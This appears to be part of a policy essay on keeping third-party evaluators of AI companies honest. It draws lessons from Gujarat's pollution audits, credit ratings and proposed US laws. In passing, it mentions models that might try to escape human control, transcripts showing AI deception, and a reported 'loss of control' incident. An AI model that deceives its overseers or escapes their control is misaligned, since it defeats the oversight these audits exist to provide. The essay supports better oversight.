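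Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of *V*. Like a government institute, such an evaluator still depends on developers for access, which it needs for its research, reputation and donors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The pressure can also affect people with no selfish motive. METR and Redwood wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after incidents, a good aim that still affected how they wrote.

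Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Even so, David Beim, a finance professor, reported that supervisory staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. The New York Fed had asked him in 2009 to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Legal powers are therefore necessary but may not be enough, especially if inspectors spend years in the same building as the people they inspect.

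### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to have an outside audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

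Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made three changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also linked auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

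Under the old system, the audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution that includes soot and dust. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors recorded false readings so that plants would pass.

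Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported truthfully on plants assigned to them but kept misreporting on plants that had hired them. This makes it very unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This modest improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than the pollution limits. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

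The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced the main ones together. It also worked under two conditions that AI lacks. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so a true report had consequences. A second engineer could also put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number. Cotra argues that the science isn't ready for the audits of AI companies that people are discussing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Two honest teams could examine the same model and disagree, which makes it hard to identify a dishonest team.

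A second team could still recheck part of an evaluator's work. If METR searches a million transcripts from a training run and reports 40 cases of deception, the second team could search a random sample of the same transcripts. It could also confirm that a given safeguard was running on a given date. These facts are less interesting than the overall probability of a catastrophe, but an evaluator that gets them wrong probably shouldn't be trusted to estimate that probability.

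### Credit ratings and choosing the judge

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, show what can happen when companies across a whole industry pay their own evaluators, as they did under the old Gujarat arrangement. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the gap between those dates as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The effect was larger for bonds that would bring in higher fees.

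The consequences were much worse when the agencies rated complicated bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Conflicts of interest were partly to blame, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

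A customer that can choose its judge gains an advantage even if every judge is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that consults all three and publishes only the most favourable report will have something reassuring to show

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

of the time. Requiring companies to disclose every evaluation they commission would prevent this, for the same reason that a trial registry helps to expose unpublished trials.

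In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that issuers could not pick the most generous agency. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. Gujarat had much the same problem, but its factories had less influence over the people writing the rules.

### Common terms and a common fund

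AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when outsiders test AI. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. A shared standard gives evaluators some bargaining power, because a company can't easily persuade one evaluator to accept terms that all the others have refused. But the forum can't punish an AI company. An evaluator can only turn down the work or report publicly that the company refused the standard's terms. A company that dislikes this can look for an evaluator that has never adopted AEF-1.

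*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), proposes four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Labels like these would help the public distinguish six weeks of approved interviews from a permanent desk next to the risk team, since both companies call their arrangement embedded evaluation. An auditor could refuse to award a level, but this would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or regulators required one.

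A pooled fund would deal with payment more directly. Developers could be required to pay into it, as with a compulsory fee for government testing, but a body independent of them would assign private evaluators, as in Gujarat. A company would then no longer control its evaluators' pay, but it would still control their access. It could give cooperative evaluators better data and delay access for critical ones, so the fund would also need a legal right of entry.

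Random assignment would also be awkward, because very few organisations are competent to inspect a frontier developer and companies already worry about evaluators who move from one laboratory to another. Some want to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fund could assign teams by lot within each speciality, keep them separate from colleagues as METR does at Anthropic, and impose a waiting period before they moved to a competitor. This would cost more, but the extra cost would be small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power.

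### Who could punish whom

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage their AI caused. A certifier could have withdrawn a developer's certificate, and the attorney general could have withdrawn a careless certifier's approval. This was a clever use of liability, which companies take seriously. But developers would have chosen among competing certifiers, all of which would have known that strict standards lose customers. The market for credit ratings has the same problem, and under SB 813 companies that found a lenient certifier would also have gained legal protection.

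AB 1405, another Californian proposal, focused on the auditors. It would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency and avoid certain conflicts of interest, and it would have let the public report them for misconduct. The register could have helped customers avoid dishonest auditors, but it would not have given auditors any power over a developer that refused to cooperate.

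Illinois's SB 315 is a frontier safety law that resembles California's SB 53 but fills its largest gap by requiring outside audits. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from developers. However, Gujarat's factories also had to be audited, and under the old system their auditors hid most of the violations. Illinois should at least recheck a random sample of audits, and ideally it should also choose the auditors.

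The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump also signed, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties. Reuters points out that it does not specify how the reviews should be conducted, so a company can satisfy it with either six weeks of limited access or a permanent team. The Accord also provides no way to complain if a company shuts an evaluator out, so the evaluator could only go to the press.

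California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same week that it announced its four agreements, without waiting for a new auditing law. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this in court, where a judge can order it to produce internal messages that its embedded evaluators aren't allowed to read. The lawsuit may also make OpenAI more cautious about letting evaluators put their findings in writing, because their reports could become evidence. A law could reduce that fear by limiting how courts use evaluators' findings, but it should not protect a company that learned of a danger from its evaluators and did nothing.
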